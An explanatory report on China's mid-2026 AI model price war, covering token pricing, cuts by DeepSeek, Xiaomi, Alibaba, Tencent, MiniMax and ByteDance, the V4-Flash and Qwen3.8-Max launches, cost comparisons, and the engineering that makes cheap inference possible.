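# China's AI model price war of mid-2026 and the pressure on ByteDance's margins

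## What do Chinese AI companies sell, and how did they come to cut prices?

The Chinese AI price war of 2026 was a series of price cuts by companies that sell access to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. It began in May, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, made a 75% discount on its largest model permanent. By mid-June five more companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, had announced cuts, promotions or cheaper models. Alibaba and DeepSeek launched further low-priced models in early August. ByteDance had been building a business that sells AI to other companies, and commentators asked how much profit such a business could keep if models became very cheap. China had seen a similar round of cuts in 2024, followed by sharp price rises in early 2026.

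### Tokens, subscriptions and margins

Sellers of language models measure use in tokens. A token is the smallest unit of text that a model processes. DeepSeek's public price list, *Models & Pricing*, gives a word, a number and a punctuation mark as examples. A thousand tokens come to about 750 English words (Lim, 2024, *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*). By March 2026 China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to the country's main data regulator (reported in Gordon, 2026, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*).

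Price lists quote a price per million tokens, usually on three lines. Output is the text the model writes, and it costs the most. Fresh input is text the provider has not processed recently, such as a new question or a new document. Cached input is text the provider has processed recently and can reuse, such as the earlier part of a long conversation that goes back to the model with every new message. It costs a small fraction of the price of fresh input. (Price lists often call the two kinds of input "cache miss" and "cache hit".)

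A customer's bill is the sum of what they spend on cached input, fresh input and output tokens, each priced separately. In June 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.003625 per million cached tokens, $0.435 per million fresh tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, its largest model. At those prices, a programming session that used 900,000 cached tokens, 100,000 fresh tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost about 9 cents, compared with about 48 cents without caching. A reported price cut may apply to only one of the three types of token, and two models with the same output price can cost very different amounts to use.

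Customers buy access in two main ways. They can pay for the tokens they use through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software call the model, or they can pay a fixed monthly subscription, which business software companies usually charge per employee, or "seat". ByteDance's workplace app Lark, called Feishu in China, is sold per seat.

Heavy use raises an API customer's bill in proportion, but a subscriber pays the same fee and the seller bears the extra computing cost. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have made this a serious problem for sellers. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Wire China that agents can raise the cost of serving one user by 10 to 100 times. Sellers respond by setting limits. Alibaba's plan for programmers cost around 200 yuan ($28.50) a month for up to 90,000 requests, but the company released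 it in small daily batches that sold out within minutes.

Cloud companies also sell models alongside their storage and computing, a business they call model-as-a-service, or MaaS. Customers don't rent machines and usually pay by the token. Alibaba's MaaS platform is Bailian, Tencent's is TokenHub, and ByteDance sells its models through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. These platforms can also carry other developers' models, so a cloud company may sell a start-up's models while competing with it.

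Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and others may run the model under its licence. When the Beijing start-up Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, eight providers besides Zhipu offered it, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). A developer that publishes its weights competes with anyone who has the chips to host them. ByteDance has kept most of its models closed. Alibaba and Zhipu have long been associated with open models, but by April 2026 they had released some of their newest ones as closed models, at least at first.

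Annualised revenue, or ARR, is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. The start-up Moonshot reached an ARR of $300 million in June 2026, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). If that figure is based on a single month, Moonshot took in about $25 million in June. It does not mean the company had already earned $300 million.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for a model seller is mainly computing. A company that spends 60 yuan on computing to earn 100 yuan has a gross margin of 40%. Net margin is the share left after all costs, including research, depreciation and tax, and it can be far below zero. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, or about 6.5 yuan for every yuan of sales. A price cut lowers gross margin at once unless costs fall too. Capital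 expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, reduces profit gradually because accountants spread it over several years. A falling share price changes neither margin, though reports on Chinese AI often lump it together with price cuts and data-centre spending as bad news.

### The companies

China's model developers include large internet companies and young start-ups, along with less expected entrants such as the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. The main names are:

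- ByteDance, a private company, owns TikTok and makes Doubao, China's most-used AI app.
- Alibaba, an online retailer and China's biggest cloud provider, makes the Qwen models. Its shares trade in Hong Kong and New York.
- Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and makes the Hunyuan models. It has a Hong Kong listing.
- DeepSeek makes language models and little else. It is private, and until 2026 it lived mostly on money from the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng.
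- Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. It was still private at the end of July 2026.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai and Knowledge Atlas, makes the GLM models. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.
- MiniMax, which earned 70% of its 2025 revenue outside China, listed in Hong Kong in the same month.

The private start-ups have been moving towards stock market listings. In July 2026, DeepSeek was considering a listing in Shanghai, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). Moonshot has since filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, according to Chinese media reports cited in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* (Osawa). *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September the company was also considering a second listing in Shanghai, partly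 because it needed cash.

### From the 2024 price war to the rises of early 2026

DeepSeek set off the first price war in early May 2024, when it released DeepSeek-V2 at about 1 yuan per million input tokens. In the middle of the month, ByteDance priced Doubao Pro, then its best model, at 0.8 yuan per million tokens, and claimed that this was 99% below the industry average for business customers. Within a week Alibaba had cut prices by up to 97%. Le's *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China's AI market* reports that the cuts covered nine Qwen models. Hours after Alibaba's cuts, the search company Baidu made two of its lighter models free, and the speech-technology company iFlytek cut its prices the next day. China had more than 200 language models at the time, and its electric car makers and cloud computing providers were already fighting price wars. Lim describes steep discounting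 as the standard way for the country's large companies to take customers from each other.

DeepSeek kept cutting prices in 2025. An older version of its *Models & Pricing* lists discounts that year of 50% on its V3 model and 75% on its R1 model between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Beijing time. In September, DeepSeek lowered its API prices by more than half when it introduced an experimental model, V3.2-Exp (DeepSeek, 2025). The price per million tokens fell from 12 yuan to 3 for output and from 4 yuan to 2 for fresh input, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek's New Release! API Costs Slashed by Over 50%* (2025). In November, Alibaba cut the price of Qwen3-Max, one of its most expensive models, by up to half, according to Reportify's *Alibaba slashes Qwen3-Max model charges up to 50%*.

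Most other companies had stopped cutting prices. From 2025, more companies held their prices steady, and the start-ups Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun raised some of theirs, according to TrendForce's *Rising Costs and Demand Drive China's LLM Price Jump* (2026).

Then, in early 2026, prices rose across much of the industry. Zhipu was first, raising the price of its subscription for programmers by at least 30% on 12 February. Li and Cash reported for Reuters that existing subscribers kept their old rates. Zhipu also raised its overseas API prices by 67% to 100%. In April it charged 8% to 17% more for its next model, according to Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Raises Prices by Another 10% and Releases GLM-5.1, Stock Surges!* (2026).

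Tencent's increase in March was the steepest. The company raised the input price of its HY2.0 Instruct model by 463%, from 0.0008 yuan to 0.004505 yuan per 1,000 tokens, according to iTiger's *Unprecedented Price Surge Hits China's Cloud Market*. The old price was the same as the one ByteDance had set for Doubao Pro in 2024.

Alibaba raised its prices for AI computing by 5% to 34%, and Baidu raised its by about 5% to 30%. Caixin's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026) attributed the increases to surging demand and more expensive hardware, especially memory chips. Tencent Cloud announced a further increase in April, according to CnTechPost's *Surging AI demand forces Tencent Cloud to increase computing service fees* (2026). Alibaba said some model services on Bailian would cost 2% to 7% more from 15 May, a change that GMT8 Press' *Rising Compute Costs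 Drive Industry Price Increases* (2026) linked to a rally in Hong Kong technology shares. ByteDance raised the price of Seedance, its video-generation service, three times in April. That month, Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, publicly warned other developers against a race to the bottom on price.

### DeepSeek's discount and the June round

DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026 at $3.48 per million output tokens, when OpenAI was charging $30 for GPT-5.5. Three days later DeepSeek took 75% off until 5 May and cut the price of cached input to a tenth of its previous level, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026). It later extended the discount to the end of May. Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* (2026) reported that on 22 May DeepSeek announced the discount would be permanent, which kept the output price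 at $0.87. In yuan, a million tokens cost 0.025 for cached input, 3 for uncached input and 6 for output.

Customers had been paying the discounted rate for weeks, so their bills did not fall on 22 May, but rivals could no longer wait for the offer to expire. The discount applied only to V4-Pro, although some reports described it as a cut to all of V4. V4-Pro's fresh input cost nearly four times as much per token as ByteDance had charged for Doubao Pro in 2024, though V4-Pro was a far more capable model.

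In 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.44 per million fresh input tokens, while Moonshot charged $0.95 for Kimi and OpenAI charged about $5 for GPT-5.5, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026). DeepSeek was seeking outside investment for the first time, at a valuation of $44 billion. It was also gaining customers. Its share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers switch freely between models, reached 23.1% in May. Analysts cited in Zhang's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* thought the price cut was meant to attract and keep developers, and that it also reflected real reductions in DeepSeek's costs.

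Xiaomi responded within days. From 27 May it cut the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99%, to DeepSeek's level, one month after its head of models had warned against such cuts. Daily use of MiMo-V2.5-Pro on OpenRouter rose by 111%, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026). Xiaomi also stopped charging more for long inputs, according to its *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026), so the saving depended on what a customer sent.

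By mid-June Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, could list five companies besides DeepSeek with offers of 50% to 99% off. They had done rather different things:

| Company | When (2026) | Model | Size of the change | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 27 May | MiMo-V2.5 series | Up to 99% | Permanent cut |
| Alibaba | Late May to June | Qwen3.7-Max | 50% | Temporary promotion |
| Tencent | 12 June | Hy-MT2-Pro | 67% on input, 56% on output | Cut to an existing model |
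| MiniMax | June | M3 | 50% | Cut to a newly released model |
| ByteDance | 15 June | Seedance 2.0 Mini | Half the price of the standard version | New, cheaper model |

Tencent's figures come from its notice, which 智通财经's *Tencent Cloud* (2026) reproduced; press reports rounded them to "nearly 70 per cent". In the same notice, Tencent halved the price of MiniMax's M3 on its platform. Some customers got this cut later than others. CloudBase, Tencent Cloud's platform for app developers, did not lower M3's price until 6 July, when it fell from 16.8 yuan to 8.4 yuan per million output tokens for inputs of ordinary length, according to CloudBase's *Notice on MiniMax-M3 Model Price Reduction* (2026).

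ByteDance's part in the round of price cuts was smaller than the headlines implied. Its Seedance 2.0 Mini, which generates video, sells for 23 yuan ($3.40) per million tokens, and ByteDance left the standard Seedance at twice that price. DeepSeek's discount has a clear link to Xiaomi's prices, which Xiaomi copied from DeepSeek, but only a weak one to ByteDance's, because DeepSeek sells no video model and Seedance has its own rivals, including one from Alibaba. Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, writes instead that the discount forced ByteDance and Tencent to follow.

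Alibaba's half-price offer ended in the week of 22 June, and a narrower one replaced it. On 23 June the company introduced what it called an off-peak discount for international users of Qoder, its coding platform. It took 80% off Qwen3.7-Max and 60% off the smaller Qwen3.7-Plus every day from 10pm to 8am Beijing time. Those hours run from 10am to 8pm on the US east coast, and Alibaba pointed out to customers in the Americas that the discount covered most of their working day (Shen, 2026, *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours*). Discounting at night makes sense for a company whose chips are busiest during the Chinese day. DeepSeek responded to the same daily pattern by telling customers on 29 June that it would double its prices during Chinese working hours.

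Not every company cut its prices. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June at the same price as its immediate predecessor, $4.40 per million output tokens. It had charged $3.20 for GLM-5 in February, which Hugging Face's *GLM-5* already called high for a Chinese model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July, cost $15 per million output tokens, about 17 times as much as V4-Pro. The US company Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, then the strongest model on general sale.

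### Had the models become interchangeable?

Analysts mainly attributed the cuts to the models having become hard to tell apart. Bank of America Securities wrote on 15 June of "limited capability gaps across incumbents". When rival products do the same job, buyers choose on price, so a seller that doesn't match a cut loses customers. API customers are especially quick to leave because switching models can require changing only a few lines of code.

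Test scores from that week partly support the idea. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines many tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding into one index. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 44 and Kimi K2.6 scored 43, which is nearly a tie. But GLM-5.2, released a day after the bank's note, scored 51.

In a separate comparison of practical office tasks, GLM-5.2 had an Elo rating of 1524, MiniMax-M3 had 1418 and V4-Pro had 1328. On the standard Elo scale, which is also used in chess, the 196-point gap between GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro means that judges would prefer GLM-5.2's work about three times in four.

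The models also differed in reliability. On a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4-Pro a score of −10 in April, against +4 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and +6 for Kimi K2.6. The leading US models scored between +20 and +33. V4-Pro was the cheapest of the Chinese group to run and also the most prone to make things up, so its low price may partly reflect a weaker product for some uses.

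Costs did not converge either, though they should among true substitutes. Running one task from the index cost about $0.05 on V4-Pro, $0.18 on MiniMax-M3, $0.31 on Kimi K2.6 and $0.46 on GLM-5.2. V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3 had the same score, but MiniMax-M3 cost more than three times as much. Some of the spread comes from output length, which a price list doesn't show. GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task, while MiniMax-M3 used 24,000.

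The evidence better supports a narrower explanation, that companies cut prices where they had close substitutes and stopped cutting when they pulled ahead. MiniMax and DeepSeek both scored 44, and both cut prices. Zhipu, seven points ahead, held its price, and Moonshot charged far more once it had a clearly stronger model, Kimi K3, which scored 57 in July.

Similar ability cannot explain why Alibaba discounted Qwen3.7-Max while Zhipu kept its price for GLM-5.2. The research group Epoch AI rates Qwen3.7-Max at 153.2 on its capability index and GLM-5.2 at 152.7, with uncertainty ranges that almost entirely overlap. Zhipu kept its price even though anyone could download and host GLM-5.2. Alibaba had not published the weights of Qwen3.7-Max and faced no such competition, yet it offered 50% off and then 80% off. A simpler explanation is that Alibaba was paying to win developers, many of them American,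 and could fund the discounts from its large cloud business.

By mid-July, US sellers had joined that contest. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave two new American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the same score as GLM-5.2, 51. They cost $0.21 and $0.26 per task, respectively, while GLM-5.2 cost $0.32, less than the firm had reported in June. Buyers who compared total costs could now save money at that level of ability by choosing an American model.

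## What did Alibaba and DeepSeek launch in early August 2026, and at what price?

DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models, on Friday 31 July 2026, and Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on Monday 3 August. News reports covered the launches together as moves in the same price war, although the models differ greatly in size and price. V4-Flash is a small, text-only model and was one of the cheapest on the market. Qwen3.8-Max is the largest model Alibaba has built. It cost about a third as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but about twenty times as much as V4-Flash.

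### DeepSeek's V4-Flash

V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had been selling a preview since April. For the July version, it kept the same design and size and redid only the post-training, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). In post-training, a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text learns to do particular kinds of work, in this case mainly the long, multi-step tasks of AI agents.

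The new training improved V4-Flash substantially. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the new version at 50 on its index, up from 40 for the preview. The new score was six points above DeepSeek's larger model, V4-Pro, and one point below both Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On the firm's comparison of office tasks, V4-Flash's Elo rating rose from 1189 to 1559, a gap at which judges would prefer the new version's work about nine times in ten. DeepSeek reported a score of 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. DeepSeek used its own testing software, but Artificial Analysis got a similar score of 79.

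V4-Flash remained weak on facts. In Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, it answered 37% of the questions correctly, no more than the preview had. It gave wrong answers to 84% of the rest, or about 53% of all questions, and declined to answer the others. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was −16, compared with −10 for V4-Pro in April.

DeepSeek charged 0.02 yuan per million tokens for cached input, 1 yuan for fresh input and 2 yuan for output. It listed the dollar prices as $0.0028, $0.14 and $0.28. Cached input, which agents use heavily, was 98% cheaper than fresh input, a larger discount than the 90% most sellers offer.

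DeepSeek also published the weights. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, found them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on the day of the release, as a 167-gigabyte download. Artificial Analysis had expected this to take some weeks. NVIDIA's *deepseek-v4-flash-0731* (2026) lists the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the model commercially or sell access to it. The hosting company SiliconFlow soon offered it at almost exactly DeepSeek's prices for output and uncached input, but charged $0.028 for cached input, ten times as much as DeepSeek.

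V4-Flash was the most-used model on the OpenRouter marketplace in the last weekly ranking before Alibaba's launch, with 7.22 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek's prices, those tokens would have cost about $2 million if all of them had been output, the most expensive kind. The actual cost was probably far lower, because much of agents' use is cached input, which is priced at a hundredth of output.

### Did DeepSeek halve its price?

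Some reports said the new version was also cheaper than the old one. Semafor's *DeepSeek releases cheaper new AI model as China’s price war intensifies* (2026) described "a 50% cut in token costs", and Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported that the release reduced API costs.

DeepSeek had not changed its list price. The dollar prices on its own API page are the ones Artificial Analysis recorded on 31 July, and the firm described them as unchanged from the April preview. *How DeepSeek V4 Price Cuts Rewrite the Cost Model for AI Agents* (2026), a blog post from 1 May, had already put V4-Flash at about 1 yuan for fresh input and 0.02 yuan for cached input. DeepSeek's change log has nothing about prices under 31 July. (That would prove little by itself, since the log also leaves out the permanent V4-Pro discount of May.)

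The 50% cut that Semafor reported probably comes from DeepSeek's plan, announced on 29 June, to double its prices in Chinese working hours. The surcharge was meant to apply from 9am to noon and 2pm to 6pm every day, starting when the official V4 models came out in mid-July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). The official V4-Flash arrived about two weeks late and without the surcharge, so customers using it in those hours paid half the planned price, but the same price as the day before. Semafor mentioned the postponed surcharge and the 50% cut separately, and may have counted one event twice. DeepSeek introduced peak pricing on 17 August and raised its off-peak prices as well.

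The new V4-Flash may also have saved customers a little by generating fewer output tokens. It generated about 206 million in Artificial Analysis' tests, 12% fewer than the preview's 234 million. At $0.28 per million, the output for all the tests cost about $58, down from $66.

### Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max

Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as V4-Flash, and uses 95 billion of them for each token. It has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to only a few of the network's many specialised parts, called experts. Each of its expert layers has 512 experts and uses 11 of them for each token. The model accepts text, images and video, and up to a million tokens in one request.

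Alibaba charged 12 yuan per million uncached input tokens and 36 yuan per million output tokens in China. Overseas customers paid $2 and $6, slightly more at the exchange rate of the time, and $0.25 for cached input. These prices come from *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). They took effect on the day of the launch, when Alibaba also promised to publish the weights a week later.

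By most measures the model was close to the American leaders but did not match the best of them. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026) reports that it scored 58 on Artificial Analysis' index, roughly level with Moonshot's Kimi K3. On Arena, where people vote on competing answers, it became the top Chinese model for text, behind Claude Fable 5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus. Gulf Times' *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that it ranked second in the world at interpreting images. The launch helped lift Alibaba's shares by 7% in Hong Kong that day.

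Alibaba's own results were more uneven than the rankings suggest. The Qwen team reported that the model scored 86.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, between Fable 5 at 84.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it scored 56.6, compared with 70 for Fable 5 and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 21.6, so Alibaba closed most of the gap in one generation. Several of the other tests in the team's comparison were Alibaba's own, and the scores for rival models came from a mix of testing software, so differences of two or three points mean little.

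### When did the weights appear, and who may use them?

Alibaba had not yet published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max when newspapers called it an open-weight model on 3 August. Its Qwen team released them as promised on 12 August, under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and released the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 14 August. Qwen3.8-Max was the first model from Alibaba's top "Max" line to have its weights published.

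The large model that people can download does less than the one Alibaba sells. It reads only text and has to reason at length before every answer. The paid service also accepts images, can answer without reasoning first and includes built-in tools. A company that hosts the published weights therefore can't offer quite the same product.

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use and resale, but wrote its own licence for Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and can run on consumer hardware, according to Alibaba. The main restriction in the Max licence, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026), which relies on other reports, applies to businesses that sell models as a service or sell an AI assistant for work. They need a separate agreement with Alibaba if their total revenue exceeds $50 million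 in any 12 consecutive months. Companies that use the model internally do not need one.

eWeek concludes that any truly successful enterprise will eventually have to pay Alibaba. That seems too strong, given the exemption for internal use: a bank could run Qwen3.8-Max for its own staff without paying, however large its revenue. The restriction falls mainly on Alibaba's competitors. ByteDance, whose revenue is far above $50 million, would presumably need Alibaba's permission to offer Qwen3.8-Max through Volcano Engine or Lark.

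A large cloud company can host V4-Flash and undercut DeepSeek on price at any time, but it would first need an agreement with Alibaba to do the same with Qwen3.8-Max.

### What one job cost

A large programming task in which an agent uses 10 million tokens of cached input, 2 million of fresh input and 0.5 million of output would cost 3.20 yuan on V4-Flash (0.20 yuan for the cached input, 2 yuan for the fresh input and 1 yuan for the output), or about 45 cents at DeepSeek's dollar prices. The same task would cost $9.50 on Qwen3.8-Max at overseas prices ($2.50, $4 and $3 respectively).

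The table adds DeepSeek's V4-Pro and two OpenAI models. The cached prices for the OpenAI models assume the usual 90% discount.

| Model | Cached input, per million | Fresh input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.45 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.02 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $1.34 |
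| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | $0.25 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $9.50 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.50 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was cheaper than the strongest American models. The job, which produces 500,000 tokens of output, costs less than a third as much on Qwen3.8-Max as on GPT-5.6 Sol. On Claude Fable 5, the output alone would cost $25, at $50 per million output tokens.

Qwen3.8-Max cost about 21 times as much as V4-Flash, though the gap depends on the kind of token. Alibaba charged 14 times as much as DeepSeek for fresh input, 21 times as much for output and 89 times as much for cached input. A job that used no cached input would cost about 17 times as much on Qwen3.8-Max, and the ratio would be higher for an agent with a very long history. Qwen3.8-Max uses about seven times as many parameters per token, which is well short of the difference in price. How DeepSeek could charge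 so little depends on what it costs to run the models.

Qwen3.8-Max costs twenty times as much as V4-Flash, but how much better it performs is less clear. Alibaba and DeepSeek both published scores for their models on the same five tests of agent work, including Terminal-Bench, and Qwen3.8-Max led by fewer than four points on each. The gap is wider on Artificial Analysis' index, which covers more than agent work, where Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 and V4-Flash scored 50. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that many business workflows don't need the very best model. V4-Flash's lower price would make it a strong option for those workflows.

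OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest American model, was a closer rival to V4-Flash than Alibaba's model was. OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, three weeks after launching it, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero*. Luna scored one point more than V4-Flash on the index, but Artificial Analysis found that V4-Flash still cost about 60% less per task, mainly because of its cheap cached input. The example job gives a similar result. This advantage depends on buying from DeepSeek itself, since at SiliconFlow's prices the same job on V4-Flash costs 68 cents, half as much again.

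### Was V4-Flash a hundred times cheaper than Claude Fable 5?

On 3 August Reuters reported that V4-Flash was more than 100 times cheaper than Claude Fable 5. The claim rests on measurements by Artificial Analysis, which worked out what each model cost on average per test:

- V4-Flash cost $0.03.
- Kimi K3 cost $0.86.
- GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.86.
- Claude Fable 5 cost $3.15.

Dividing $3.15 by 3 cents gives 105, but the 3 cents is rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 90 to 126. It is therefore fair to say "about a hundredfold", but "more than 100 times" is slightly too precise.

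The tests were the nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis' index, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* (2026). V4-Flash ran at its highest reasoning setting. Some of the evaluations are science questions with short answers, and others are long tasks, such as preparing office documents or using software tools to help a bank's customers. The 3 cents is an average over all nine, so a company whose work resembled only one of them could see a very different ratio.

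V4-Flash's price advantage was smaller per test than per output token. Fable 5 cost 179 times as much as V4-Flash per output token, but only about 105 times as much per test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the ratios were 107 and 62. V4-Flash may have used more tokens than the other models for each answer, or fresh input may have made up much of the bill, since GPT-5.6 Sol's price for fresh input was only 36 times V4-Flash's.

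Axios compared the list prices of a million output tokens, which were 28 cents on V4-Flash and $25 on Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison doesn't account for how much work each model gets done with those tokens.

The cost per test understates the cost of a completed task, because the average includes tests the model failed. V4-Flash completed 31% of the banking tasks. If a customer could rerun a task until it succeeded, with the same chance each time, it would take a little over three attempts on average. At 3 cents per attempt, that is still only about 10 cents.

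Checking the work is likely to cost far more than repeating it. V4-Flash costs $3.12 less per test than Fable 5, which is about six minutes' pay for someone earning $30 an hour. That saving disappears if an employee needs six minutes longer to check and correct V4-Flash's output than Fable 5's.

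## How could models be sold so cheaply?

DeepSeek could sell V4-Flash at 28 cents per million output tokens mainly because the model needs very little computing per token. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said its prices were high enough to recover the cost of the hardware in ten months. They did not yet cover all of the company's research, which relied on investors' money.

### What it costs to serve a token

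Most of the cost of serving a token is chip time. A company that buys or rents AI chips pays for them whether or not customers use them. The cost per token is therefore roughly the hourly cost of a server divided by the number of tokens it handles in an hour.

Suppose, in round numbers, that a server with eight chips costs $16 an hour and can generate 100 million tokens in that time. A million tokens then cost 16 cents, so a price of 28 cents makes a profit. If customers keep the server busy only half the time, a million tokens cost 32 cents and the same price makes a loss. Electricity matters much less. A server of this kind draws roughly 10 kilowatts, which at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs 80 cents an hour, or 5% of the total.

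Input tokens cost less to process than output tokens. A model can read thousands of input tokens at once, but it writes one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to fetch the parameters in use from its memory. Providers use each fetch to generate tokens for many customers at once. Memory limits how many customers they can serve together, because the model stores data about the earlier tokens in each customer's conversation, called the KV cache. A smaller cache per customer lets each chip serve more customers at once.

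### How V4 reduces the work

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on both V4 models, explains how V4-Flash uses so little computing. In each of the model's 43 layers, a routing step picks 6 of 256 specialised experts for each token, and another expert handles every token. The model therefore uses only 13 billion parameters per token, under 5% of its total. A conventional model of the same size would need over 20 times as much arithmetic per token. DeepSeek's previous main model, V3.2, used 37 billion parameters per token.

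The idle experts still take up memory, so this design works best at a large scale. A big host spreads the experts over many chips and needs enough customers to keep them all busy. Sending each token's data to the chips that hold the right experts also takes time. DeepSeek hides this delay by computing one group of experts while the data for the next group is in transit. In its tests, this made the models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong conventional software. DeepSeek published the version of its software for Nvidia chips, so rival hosts can use it. DeepSeek also stores most of the experts' parameters at four bits each, so the model fits on fewer chips.

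Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it, becomes the main cost in very long texts. In the standard design the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. V4-Flash uses two shortcuts, which alternate from layer to layer:

- In one, the model merges every 4 tokens into a single entry, gives each entry a quick relevance score and works in full only with the best 512.
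- In the other, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and works with all the entries.

Both shortcuts also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text usually matters most. In a text of a million tokens, the first shortcut produces 250,000 entries, and the model uses 512 of them at a time. The second produces about 7,800 entries.

At that length, V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed and 7% of the cache. Few requests are that long, however. On a short question, attention takes little computation, and most of the saving comes from using 13 billion parameters instead of V3.2's 37 billion. V4-Flash would then need around 35% of V3.2's computation.

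Reusing cached input saves still more, so DeepSeek's steep discount for it reflects a real saving. DeepSeek reads its stored notes on the earlier text from disk and skips most of the work of processing that text again. Compression makes most of these notes small enough to store in full. The uncompressed notes on recent tokens are about eight times as bulky, so DeepSeek can leave them out and rebuild them by rereading the end of the conversation. This takes 128 tokens for each of the 43 layers, or about 5,500 tokens, which is under 6% of the work in a conversation of 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek can also save the uncompressed notes at intervals, which uses more disk space but less computing.

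DeepSeek has continued to lower these costs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its September report, describes a successor to V4-Flash that has almost twice as many parameters, 552 billion, but uses only 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. This suits agents, which read far more than they write. The new model's cache takes up about a quarter as much chip memory as V4-Flash's and about an eighth as much disk space. At 890 bytes per token, the cache for a million-token conversation takes up less than a gigabyte of chip memory.

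### Serving cost and training cost

A developer pays for training once, however many tokens it later sells. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as serving one, so the training run took about as much arithmetic as serving 96 trillion tokens. Customers on OpenRouter alone were using 7.22 trillion V4-Flash tokens a week, and at that rate would reach 96 trillion in about 13 weeks. This comparison understates the relative cost of training, because cached tokens need little arithmetic to serve and the estimate leaves out failed experiments, later training and researchers' pay.

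Liang told investors at a meeting in May that DeepSeek sets prices so that its hardware pays for itself in ten months, which he called a sixfold profit. The two figures are consistent if chips last five years, or 60 months. Hardware would then account for about a sixth of the price, or just under 5 cents of V4-Flash's 28. If chips last only three years, it would account for about 8 cents. Electricity and staff may add to these costs.

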